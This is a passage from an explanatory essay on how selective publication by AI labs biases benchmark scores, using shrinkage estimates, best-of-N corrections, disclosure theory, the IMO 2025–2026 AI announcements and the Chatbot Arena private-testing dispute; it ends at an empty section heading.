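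With enough data, there is a way around this. García Rasines's notes present Tweedie's formula, which gives the shrunken estimate without a prior:

$$E[\theta \mid s] = s + \sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{ds} \log f(s)$$

Here f(s) describes how common each score is among all models, and the last term is the slope of its logarithm. For Heron the slope is −12/80 and the noise variance is 16, which again gives 69.6. If labs publish every score above the cutoff, those scores have the same relative frequencies as in the full distribution, so the slope is the same. But measuring the slope takes many scores. The example in the notes has 5,000 observations, far more than the number of models with published scores on any one benchmark.

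A more common error is to take each score at face value, without using a prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. A flat prior treats every value as equally likely beforehand, so it applies no shrinkage. With that prior, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so for 95.1% of all the quantities but only 65.4% of the selected ones. With the correct prior and no other correction, they contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected ones.

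The benefit is smaller in real data. Mudd and colleagues compared estimates from the first run with results from the second for 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Their version of shrinkage reduced the average error by 21%, while a simpler version, which shrank all experiments by the same rule, reduced it by 12%. The unadjusted intervals were wide enough in this case, covering 92% of results when they were meant to cover 90%.

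The publication rule also fails to cancel if the lab used evidence that the reader can't see. Suppose the lab ran Heron a second time in private and published the 72% only because the second run also reached 70%. Publication is then evidence of higher ability, and the estimate rises to 71.6%. If the lab instead published the 72% after a private run below 70%, and readers knew this, the estimate would drop to 67.8%. A reader who knows only that some private evidence existed can't tell which way to correct the estimate.

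### The best of ten runs

Hidden attempts are the most worrying case for benchmarks, because running a test again is easy and leaves no public trace. Suppose Heron's lab ran the benchmark ten times and published the highest score, 72%. For that to happen, one run had to score 72% and the other nine had to score less. The probability of a published score s from N runs is therefore:

$$f_N(s \mid \theta) = N \, f(s \mid \theta) \, F(s \mid \theta)^{N-1}$$

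F(s | θ) is the chance that a single run scores below s. The last factor depends on ability, so it doesn't cancel. If Heron's ability were 64%, the other nine runs would all score below 72% about 81% of the time. If its ability were 72%, each run would have an even chance of beating 72%, so all nine would fall short only 0.2% of the time. A published best of 72% is therefore evidence that Heron's ability is below 72%.

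A normal approximation makes the correction easy to work out. As with the ten systems earlier, the highest of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.2 points here. Subtracting this from 72 leaves 65.8. The highest of ten also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points instead of 4, so it needs less shrinkage:

$$60 + \frac{64}{64 + 5.5} \times 5.8 \approx 65.4$$

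The exact formula gives the same answer to one decimal place. A published 72% therefore implies an ability of 69.6% if it came from a single run and about 65% if it was the best of ten.

Senn makes this point about laboratory measurements. Selecting the highest result from ten different treatments doesn't change what someone with a firm prior should conclude from that result. But someone who learns that a reported average is the highest from ten samples of the same treatment must allow for the selection.

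Hidden variants lie somewhere between these two cases. If the ten variants differed as much as models from different labs, 69.6% would still be the best estimate. But variants of one model share most of their training. If half of the variance in ability is shared by all ten, the best estimate for the released variant is about 68.3%. The estimate falls because nine related variants scored below 72%, which suggests that the whole family is weaker than the one published score implies.

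The example has more noise than some benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified that correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points. With noise of 2 points, a single score of 72% would imply an ability of 71.3%, and a 72% that was the best of ten scores would imply 68.7%.

### Estimating the publication rule from many studies

Scientific journals have the same problem, known as publication bias. Journals don't disclose their publication rule, so researchers have developed models to estimate it. One family of models goes back to a 1992 model by the statistician Larry Hedges, in which the chance of publication depends on a result's statistical significance. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Andrews and Kasy use a related model and prove what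 kinds of data are enough to recover the rule.

One way to measure this selection is to repeat published studies. Suppose a second team repeats each published experiment in the same way and reports whatever it finds. Without selection, a significant original followed by an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse, because both studies measure the same thing equally well. If 30 pairs have a significant original and an insignificant repeat, and only 3 have the reverse, then significant results were about ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Andrews and Kasy show how to adjust for repeats that are larger or smaller than the originals.

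The other kind is a set of studies that differ in precision. Small studies have noisier results than large ones, so a plot of their results should look like a blurred version of the plot for large studies. If insignificant results are missing from the plot for small studies, selection is the likely reason. This inference requires the extra assumption that small and large studies don't investigate systematically different effects.

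Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, which another team had repeated. Using the repeats, they estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one. Using the published results alone, they estimated 3.8%. Two of the 18 original confidence intervals included an effect of zero, and 12 did after correction. The corrected estimates were fairly close to the results of the repeats. However, the other team had picked the most important significant finding from each paper, so the 2.9% reflects that team's choices as well as the journals'.

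Selection doesn't always favour striking results. In studies of whether deworming increases children's weight, Andrews and Kasy found that insignificant results seemed more likely to be included, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no selection.

As with gold medals and releases, both methods reveal the ratio between the publication rates but not how much went unpublished overall. They also recover the distribution of true effects across all studies, published or not. A Bayesian needs that distribution as a prior, so these models are useful even though the publication rule cancels out of the final step.

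### Why launch tables are rarely enough

A launch page with eight scores contains very little information about the missing scores. Suppose half of a lab's results are weak, and it publishes weak results a fifth as often as strong ones. If the results are independent, all eight published scores will be strong 23% of the time. If the lab publishes weak results only a twentieth as often, this happens 68% of the time. Eight strong scores are therefore only about three times as likely from the more selective lab. If the model is so good that 90% of its results are strong, a lab that publishes everything will show eight strong scores 43% of the time, so the published scores alone can't show whether the model is very good or the lab is selective.

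A model's scores in a launch table aren't independent, because a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on another. Launch tables are also harder to pool than journal articles. Economists have a fixed threshold for significance, so Andrews and Kasy could look for missing results just below it. A lab's threshold for publishing is more likely to be a rival's latest score, which differs between benchmarks and can change within weeks.

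The two kinds of data are also hard to match with benchmark results. SWE-bench Verified has more tasks than GPQA Diamond has questions, so their scores differ in precision, but the two benchmarks also measure different abilities, which breaks the assumption that small and large studies investigate similar effects. Independent reruns are the natural equivalent of repeated experiments, but they would reveal the publication rule only if there were many of them, they used the same harness and settings as the lab, and whoever ran them published every result. If the harness differs, a lower score in the rerun may just reflect that difference.

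### Trying several rules

When the data aren't enough to determine the publication rule, a reader can do a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming several rules in turn and seeing how much the answer changes. The table shows this analysis for Heron's published 72%, with the standard deviations above and three guesses for the average ability of all models. The rows for a best result use the normal approximation.

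| How the 72% came about | Average ability 55% | Average ability 60% | Average ability 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run; a private second run also reached 70% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| Single run; publication depended only on the score | 68.6% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| Best of two runs | 67.6% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Best of ten variants, half of the variance in common | 67.7% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Best of five runs | 66.1% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
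| Best of ten runs | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The number of times the lab ran the test affects the estimate more here than the prior does. Changing the assumed average ability by ten points moves the estimate by two points at most, while going from one run to ten moves it by about four. A reader with limited time would do better to find out how many runs there were than to refine a guess about the typical model.

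The analysis is most useful for making decisions. Suppose a buyer is choosing between Heron and a rival whose ability she puts at 68%, based on her own tests. If the average ability is 60%, Heron has the higher estimated ability when its 72% was a single run or the best of two. If it was the best of three, Heron's estimate falls to 67.6% and the rival is the better choice. Her decision therefore depends on whether the lab is likely to have run the test three times, and she doesn't need to know its exact publication rule.

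## What does it mean when a lab publishes no result?

The absence of a result that readers could have expected is also evidence. If a lab is more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, a missing result should lower our estimate of how well its system did. How far the estimate should fall depends on how readily the lab publishes good results, whether it has had time to publish, and whether it ran the test at all.

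### The AlphaProof forecast after silence

In the AlphaProof example, the initial chance of gold was 70%, and Google was assumed to publish 95% of golds and 40% of lesser results. Across 1,000 such contests, Google would publish 785 results. Only 35 of the 215 unpublished results would be golds, so if Google says nothing, the chance of gold falls from 70% to 16%.

Publishing no result lowers the chance by 54 points, whereas a published result of unknown quality raises it by only 15. The missing result moves the estimate further because it is rarer. The average over all 1,000 contests must still be 70%, so a large drop in 215 cases balances a small rise in the other 785.

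After silence, the chance of a gold depends on the ratio between the chances of *not* publishing, which are 5% for a gold and 60% for anything less, whereas after a release it depended only on the ratio between the two publication rates. This makes the answer very sensitive to how often Google would publish a gold, which outsiders can barely guess. If Google would publish 99% of golds instead of 95%, the chance of a gold after silence would be 4%, and if it would publish 90%, the chance would be 28%. If Google were secretive and published 19% of golds and 8% of other results, silence would hardly change the estimate, and the chance would still be 67%.

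The 16% also applies only if Google has had enough time to announce a result. Nearly every lab is silent the day after an exam, whatever its result, so silence that early is weak evidence of how a lab did. The table uses the original rates and assumes that gold medals and lesser results take equally long to announce.

| Share of eventual announcements that would have appeared by now | Chance of gold if Google is still silent |
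|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| All | 16% |

Most of the drop in the estimate comes late. By the time half of the announcements would have appeared, a forecaster should have lowered it by only ten points.

### Why silence should unravel

The 95% and 40% are invented, and they don't explain why a lab would choose such rates. Economists have worked on this question since 1981, when Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* argued that sellers should end up revealing almost everything.

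For benchmarks, their argument needs five assumptions. Every lab has a score, and readers know it does. A lab can withhold its score but can't falsify it. Publishing costs nothing. Labs want readers to think as highly of their models as possible. Readers draw the right conclusion when a lab publishes no score.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at first no lab publishes. Readers can't tell the models apart, so they estimate that each one scores the average, 0.5. Every lab with a score above 0.5 would do better to publish. Once those labs have published, readers know that the remaining labs are all below 0.5 and estimate their scores at 0.25. Every lab between 0.25 and 0.5 then gains by publishing, and the estimate for the rest drops to 0.125. After ten rounds, only labs with scores below about 0.001 still haven't published.

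If all labs scoring below some cutoff stayed silent, readers would estimate their scores at half the cutoff, and the best of those labs would gain by publishing. This holds for any cutoff above zero, so the cutoff keeps falling, a process economists call unravelling. Eventually, readers correctly assume that any lab that publishes no result has the lowest possible score.

Real labs leave plenty of results unpublished, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

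### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that publishing is free and considers managers whose disclosures may harm their own firm, for example by helping its competitors. Publishing has similar drawbacks for an AI lab. The lab may have to pay experts to grade proofs, and a score can show rivals which methods are worth copying.

Suppose publishing reduces a lab's payoff by k, in the same units as the score. A lab at the cutoff c gets c − k if it publishes. If it doesn't, it gets c/2, readers' estimate of an unpublished score. Setting these equal gives c = 2k. If k is 0.1, labs scoring below 0.2 don't publish, and readers estimate their scores at 0.1.

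The benefit of publishing also depends on what readers already believe. If everyone knows that all the scores lie between 0.9 and 1, readers will estimate a silent lab's score at 0.95. Publishing even a perfect score would raise that estimate by only 0.05. If publishing is worthwhile only when it raises the estimate by more than 0.1, no lab will publish, and readers will have no reason to think a silent lab scored badly.

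### When readers don't know whether there is a result

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) assumes that publishing costs a firm nothing but that readers don't know whether the firm has anything to disclose. The second assumption fits AI labs well because outsiders seldom know which tests a lab has run.

Let q be the probability that a lab has run the test. Scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that never took the test would have scored 0.5 on average. A lab with a score publishes it if it is above the cutoff c. Silent labs are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all labs have no score, and a share qc have one below the cutoff, with an average of c/2. Readers can't separate the two groups, so they use the average of the mixture. At the cutoff, a lab must be indifferent between publishing c and accepting that average:

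$$c = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qc\cdot\frac{c}{2}}{(1-q) + qc}$$

Multiplying out gives qc² + 2(1 − q)c − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is:

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{1-q} - (1-q)}{q}$$

When q = 0.5, half of labs have no score and the cutoff is 0.41. Of 1,000 labs, 500 have no score, 207 have a score below the cutoff and don't publish it, and 293 publish. The 707 labs that don't publish have an average expected score of 0.41, so a lab at the cutoff gains nothing by publishing, and the unravelling stops there.

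| Probability that the lab has a score (q) | Cutoff, and readers' estimate after silence | Labs that are silent | Silent labs that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the cutoff falls slowly to zero and Dye's result becomes the same as Grossman's and Milgrom's. Even when readers are 90% sure that a lab has a score, a lab that scored 0.2 can still hide among those that never ran the test.

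Suppose a lab releases a model called Heron and publishes its scores on eight of twelve benchmarks. For one of the other four, a buyer initially thinks any score between 40% and 80% is equally likely, so her estimate is 60%. She also assumes the lab would publish a score of 50% or higher and withhold anything lower. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the lab ran the benchmark, the missing score should lower her estimate to 57%. If she initially thought the chance was 90%, it should lower her estimate to about 50%.

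A reader can use public facts to roughly estimate how likely it is that a lab ran a test without publishing the result. A lab has almost certainly run a cheap multiple-choice test that it reported for its previous three models, but it may well have skipped a new test that needs days of computing or paid graders.

When readers can't tell whether a lab ran the test, labs with bad scores benefit at the expense of labs with no score. If there is a 50% chance that a lab ran it (q = 0.5), readers estimate a score of 0.41 for a lab that never did, although its model would have scored 0.5 on average. The lab can't easily correct this estimate, because proving that no result exists is much harder than showing one.

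Dye's model also assumes that q is the same for strong and weak systems, which is doubtful for AI. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its model on the 2025 IMO problems after seeing how it did on related tasks. If labs with strong systems take a test 80% of the time and labs with weak ones 20%, a weak system is four times as likely as a strong one to have no score. In that case, readers should lower their estimate of a system even if its lab truthfully says it never ran the test.

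All these models assume that a lab wants to look as capable as possible, which is not always true when the ability is dangerous.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

Unravelling also fails if readers overestimate labs that publish no result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The other, the receiver, then acted on whatever the sender had disclosed. The experimenters also asked both players about their beliefs, so that they could compare what the players did with what the players expected.

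Suppose the secret in a game like this is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. If every sender kept quiet, the best guess would be 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 would disclose. The best guess after silence would then be 2, so senders with a 3 would disclose too, followed by senders with a 2. The theory therefore predicts that a receiver who has worked this out will guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

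Senders in the game instead disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was not simply a mistake.

In the unravelling example, low-scoring labs can stay silent if some readers are too trusting. Suppose every lab has a score and publishing is free, but a share n of readers are trusting, meaning they ignore silence and assume any silent lab scored 0.5. The rest reason correctly. If labs care about readers' average opinion, they stay silent when their score is below a cutoff c, which satisfies c = n/2 + (1 − n)c/2, so c = n/(1 + n). If half of readers are trusting, labs with scores below 1/3 stay silent. Their average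 score is 0.17, so trusting readers overrate them by 0.33 on average. If only a fifth of readers are trusting, labs with scores below 1/6 still stay silent.

The experiment used a stylised game, and people who judge AI systems for a living may be more suspicious than its receivers were. But the receivers became warier when the experimenters revealed the secret after each round, and professionals rarely get that feedback. A lab's unpublished scores usually stay unpublished, so readers who have been too generous rarely find out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should "help customers to understand the sound of silence".

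### The market before the 2025 announcements

In July 2025, forecasters had to judge what a lack of news meant for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, had a market on whether an AI would do so at any IMO by the end of the year. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, a forum commenter wrote that the odds of an IMO gold had been 50% a week earlier, and that a lack of news about anyone trying had driven them down to about 26%. In another discussion, one commenter put the Manifold market at about 40% just before the announcement, and another recalled about 85% earlier in the year. These figures are recollections and don't quite agree, so it is safer to conclude that the price fell than to say by how much.

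If the price did fall from 50% to 26%, the odds of a gold fell from 1 to 1 to about 0.35 to 1. Bettors who changed their bets only because of the silence were treating it as almost three times as likely if there was no gold as if there was one.

The IMO was working officially with some AI developers for the first time, and its judges had certified their results. According to a news report carried by GDN Online, the IMO asked these companies to wait until 28 July before publishing. A company that complied would have been silent in the days after the exam whether it had won gold or failed completely, so its silence should have left the estimate unchanged, as in the first row of the table for AlphaProof.

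OpenAI hadn't entered through the IMO and published its result on Saturday 19 July. It told reporters that a member of the IMO board had given it permission to publish after that day's closing ceremony. Google still hadn't announced a result. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later explained on X, in a post that Willison reproduced, that the company had waited because the board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to get their acclaim first. On Monday the IMO let the cooperating companies publish early, and Google announced its gold. Anyone who had taken Google's silence over the weekend as a sign of failure would have been wrong, although rumours of its gold were already circulating online.

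Bettors had some better reasons to lower their odds. The forum commenter cited a lack of news that anyone was *trying*, which mattered because the market would pay out only if a lab entered, won gold and published the result. MathArena had also tested public models on the new problems and released the results before OpenAI's announcement. The best model earned only about 32% of the marks, which could have lowered the price even if no bettor had considered the labs' silence.

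It was also unclear which labs could have had an official result. About two weeks before the exam, Joseph Myers pointed out in an online exchange among Lean users that the IMO's marking schemes are not public (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He thought developers who wanted a proper independent assessment of proofs in ordinary language should have approached the organisers "some time ago" to arrange for coordinators to mark them. A lab that hadn't done this could still hire its own graders, as OpenAI did, but it couldn't get a score from the IMO. In Dye's terms, q was well below 1 for an officially graded result.

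*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that the IMO had no formal rules for AI entrants that year. The post also mentions a concern about transparency, since the IMO publishes human contestants' marks even when they score zero on a problem. A company could hide a poor result by not publishing it.

### AlphaProof's earlier silence

Google had been silent about AlphaProof since long before the 2025 contest. Epoch AI was surprised that Google hadn't sought attention at the USAMO (the US national olympiad) or the Putnam (the leading American contest for university students).

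These two earlier silences make the next one weaker evidence of a poor result. Suppose there was an even chance after the 2024 IMO that Google had stopped publishing AlphaProof's contest results, however good they were. If it hadn't stopped, it still publishes 95% of impressive results and 40% of others. Suppose also that AlphaProof has an independent 70% chance of an impressive result at each contest. After two silent contests, the probability that Google has stopped publishing rises from 50% to 96%. Silence at the 2025 IMO then lowers the chance of gold only from 70% to 69%, whereas it would have lowered it to 60% without the two earlier silences.

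A long silence can therefore be much better evidence about a lab's publishing habits than about its latest result. But the calculation assumes that AlphaProof was just as good whether or not Google had stopped publishing. If Google stopped because AlphaProof was no longer improving, the earlier silences were already evidence of a worse result, and a forecaster should have forecast less than 70% before the IMO began.

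Google's announcement that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO suggests that the company had simply moved on to other work. It was willing to publish a result from that contest for a model it planned to sell. Burnham thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on data generated by AlphaProof. If so, AlphaProof may have remained useful to Google without appearing in any announcement.

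### Who published in 2026

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai: Huawei, with a system called Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), with a model called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) describes the two companies as the first labs to announce their scores and says others might follow within days.

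After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a time limit. IMO organisers graded these answers separately from the students' contest. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that, according to Xiaohongshu, the rules banned any human help during the test, including choosing between the system's solutions. The rule would still allow software to pick the best of many attempts. The newspaper adds that the companies had not published enough detail for outsiders to compare computing resources or the number of attempts.

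Four other systems have perfect scores, but the grading was much weaker. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said on LinkedIn that he gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those answers, and that much of the press treated all six scores as equivalent.

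Google and OpenAI both reached gold level in 2025, but neither appears to have announced a 2026 score of its own. More than two months have passed, which is long enough to start interpreting their silence. But a perfect score would only have matched what two companies had already announced, and as in Verrecchia's model, a lab has little reason to publish a result that would hardly change anyone's opinion. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a lab's best system would have scored a perfect 42, and thinks the lab would publish a perfect score 30% of the time and a lower one 5% of the time. If the lab publishes nothing, the reader should still be 93% sure.

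Das's test is some evidence against a hidden weakness in OpenAI's system, although the grading was unofficial. None of the four systems he tested came from Google, so a judgement about Google has to rest on its earlier record and its results elsewhere.

Xiaohongshu was selective too. Its dots-note-3.0, which got a perfect IMO score, is the lightest of three models in its family. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives no IMO score for the two larger ones, jazz and aria. They may never have taken the test. If they did, they could at best have equalled the smaller model, and a lower score would have been awkward.

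Silence is harder to interpret when it comes from companies that few people were watching. Jurnalul describes the same procedure for every participating company, but the coverage doesn't give the number that took part, so a company could have submitted six proofs, lost marks on two and published nothing. If the IMO published a list of AI entrants, readers would know that each company on it had a score. For those companies q would be 1, and readers could again infer a poor score from silence, as Grossman and Milgrom argued.

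## How much does choosing the best of many private attempts raise a score?

Outsiders can rarely count a lab's hidden attempts, so they usually have to guess how much those attempts raised a published score. There is better evidence from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. In early 2025, researchers counted some of the unreleased variants that companies were testing there and estimated that this testing could add up to 100 points to a model's rating. The site's operators estimated the effect at about 11 points. The estimates differ mostly because the two groups disagree about what counts as bias.

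### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The team's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes this method and calls each contest a battle.

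A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which each competitor has a rating and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

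A 10-point lead gives A a 51% chance of winning, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%. Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of its 100 battles with B, and B wins 60 of its 100 with C, A's rating comes out about 70 points above B's and 140 above C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if there are no recorded battles between them.

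The best models have very similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model on the leaderboard had a win rate of only 58% against the 20th. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or three points per place, so a small error in a rating can move a model several places.

### Testing in private

A company can enter an unreleased model in Arena under an anonymous label. Visitors vote on it as they would on any other model, then Arena privately gives the company the result and removes the model. The company can test several variants this way and release the one with the highest rating, and outsiders never learn how the others did. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts over 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models.

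In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which companies were making many private attempts. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study. Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named one company, they attributed the model to that company.

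"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from Reka, a smaller company, and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate their origin. The three-month study period ended just before Meta launched its Llama 4 models, so it probably covered Meta's busiest period, and the counts may understate how many variants companies with no upcoming launch normally test.

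Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the lead changed hands in November 2024. A Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and a different Google model took first place on the 21st. They argue that a company could hardly take the lead twice in a week with different models unless it was testing several at once. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't show how many models Google was testing.

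The researchers described the testing policy as undisclosed and said that it favoured a few large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both points. LMArena says that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena also promised in the reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. A company that read the earlier rules could have known that private tests existed without realising that it could run 27 of them.

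### The researchers' estimate

The best of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one of them, as the earlier example of five systems showed. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this adds to an Arena rating by taking a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recording the highest rating as the number of variants rose to 50.

One summary in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same family, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. They imply different spreads in the variants' ratings. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of 27 points, while a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies 65.

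The researchers also ran an experiment on the real site. In March 2025 Cohere entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some benchmarks. They got ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

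LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that the researchers had left these margins out. The revised paper includes them, at roughly 21 points either way for each copy. If they are 95% intervals, as is usual, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 38 points between the two versions of the larger model only about 3% of the time, so some of that gap was probably real.

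A company can still benefit when the margins overlap because, as Hays and colleagues note, Arena's ranking does not allow ties. A company that released only the better of two identical copies, each with as much noise as Cohere's, would gain 6 points on average.

### Arena's reply

The Arena team responded to the simulation in a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objecting mainly that the researchers had not simulated the Arena. According to the team, the researchers had drawn random numbers from normal distributions with a mean of 1200 and an arbitrary variance, and plotted the largest. The result would then depend entirely on the variance they chose. The revised paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, so the team's main criticism may apply only to the original version, but the choice of variance matters in both.

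The note also gives a scaling law for the bias that comes from picking the highest of M ratings, each based on n battles. The bias grows with the logarithm of M and shrinks as n grows. For normally distributed noise, the standard result is approximately:

$$\text{bias} \approx C \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}}$$

C is a constant that depends on the rating scale. Going from 10 variants to 50 raises the expected bias by less than half, while quadrupling the votes halves it. The team argues that the bias must be tiny in practice because there are at most 50 variants, each with at least 3,000 votes. In the team's simulation, which started from real Arena data and used identical submissions, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points.

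A rough calculation supports this figure. Against evenly matched opponents, a win rate from 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. On average, the highest of 50 identical variants would be 2.25 standard deviations, or 14 points, above the mean. That is close to the team's 11 and far below 100.

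The team also argues that the bias should fade after a model's release, because Arena keeps collecting votes and the new ones played no part in the company's choice. It adds that if the variants really do differ, a company does nothing wrong by picking the best one, because helping to find the best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

### How much of the gain is luck?

We can test both sides' claims by splitting the gain in two. A variant's true rating is the one it would get with unlimited votes. If true ratings within a family have a standard deviation of τ, and noise adds a standard deviation of σ, the best of M variants has an expected published gain of:

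$$a_M\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{a_M\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{a_M\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

Here a_M is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. For Meta's 27 variants, a_M is 2.0. The real part is how much Arena's visitors truly prefer the chosen variant to the family's average. The table gives the gain in rating points for 27 variants, using invented spreads because nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 did.

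| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of true ratings | Published gain | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 (identical copies) | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 (identical copies) | 22.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29.7 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 8.8 |

Choosing the best of many variants raises a score by a large amount only when the variants really differ. With 3,000 votes per variant, about 47 of the 50 points that Singh and colleagues gained from 20 variants would reflect real differences, and 3 would be luck. Luck would account for only 1 of the 100 points gained from ten variants. The Arena team is therefore right that these figures combine real differences with statistical error, and that the error is the smaller part.

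But a few points can matter on this leaderboard. At three points per place, the team's own figure of 11 points is worth almost four places near the top. Hays and colleagues at MIT studied what happens when companies publicly enter identical copies of a model, with no private testing. They proved that an extra copy helps a company whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in rank with one or a few copies, even though the researchers assumed that visitors vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

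Fresh votes remove the luck, but how quickly depends on whether Arena still counts the old ones. If 27 identical variants get 3,000 votes each, luck inflates the winner's rating by 12.7 points. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the winner's original 3,000 reduces the inflation to 7.6 points, and adding 27,000 reduces it to 1.3. If Arena counted only the fresh votes, the bias would disappear at once, although the new rating would have its own random error.

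The real part of the gain lasts. People who want to use the released model have no reason to object to it, since they get the variant that was selected. The gain is more of a problem for someone comparing two companies. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because its maker tested many variants while the stronger family's maker submitted only one. The weaker family's released model may please visitors more, but the stronger family's maker might have had an even better variant that it never tried.

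Singh and colleagues showed that companies could test many variants and keep the weak results private, and that at least one company did so on a large scale. They had no access to the ratings of the rejected variants, and they did not show that the practice inflated any particular rating by 50 or 100 points. The Arena team showed that luck alone adds little to a model's rating once it has thousands of votes, but this finding does not show how much Meta's best variant differed from the other 26.

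Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Soon afterward, Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this didn't address the point he found most interesting, that a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a footnote for the top model listing how many variants were tested and all their ratings. Readers could use those figures to estimate τ, which they otherwise have to guess.

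### Votes as training material

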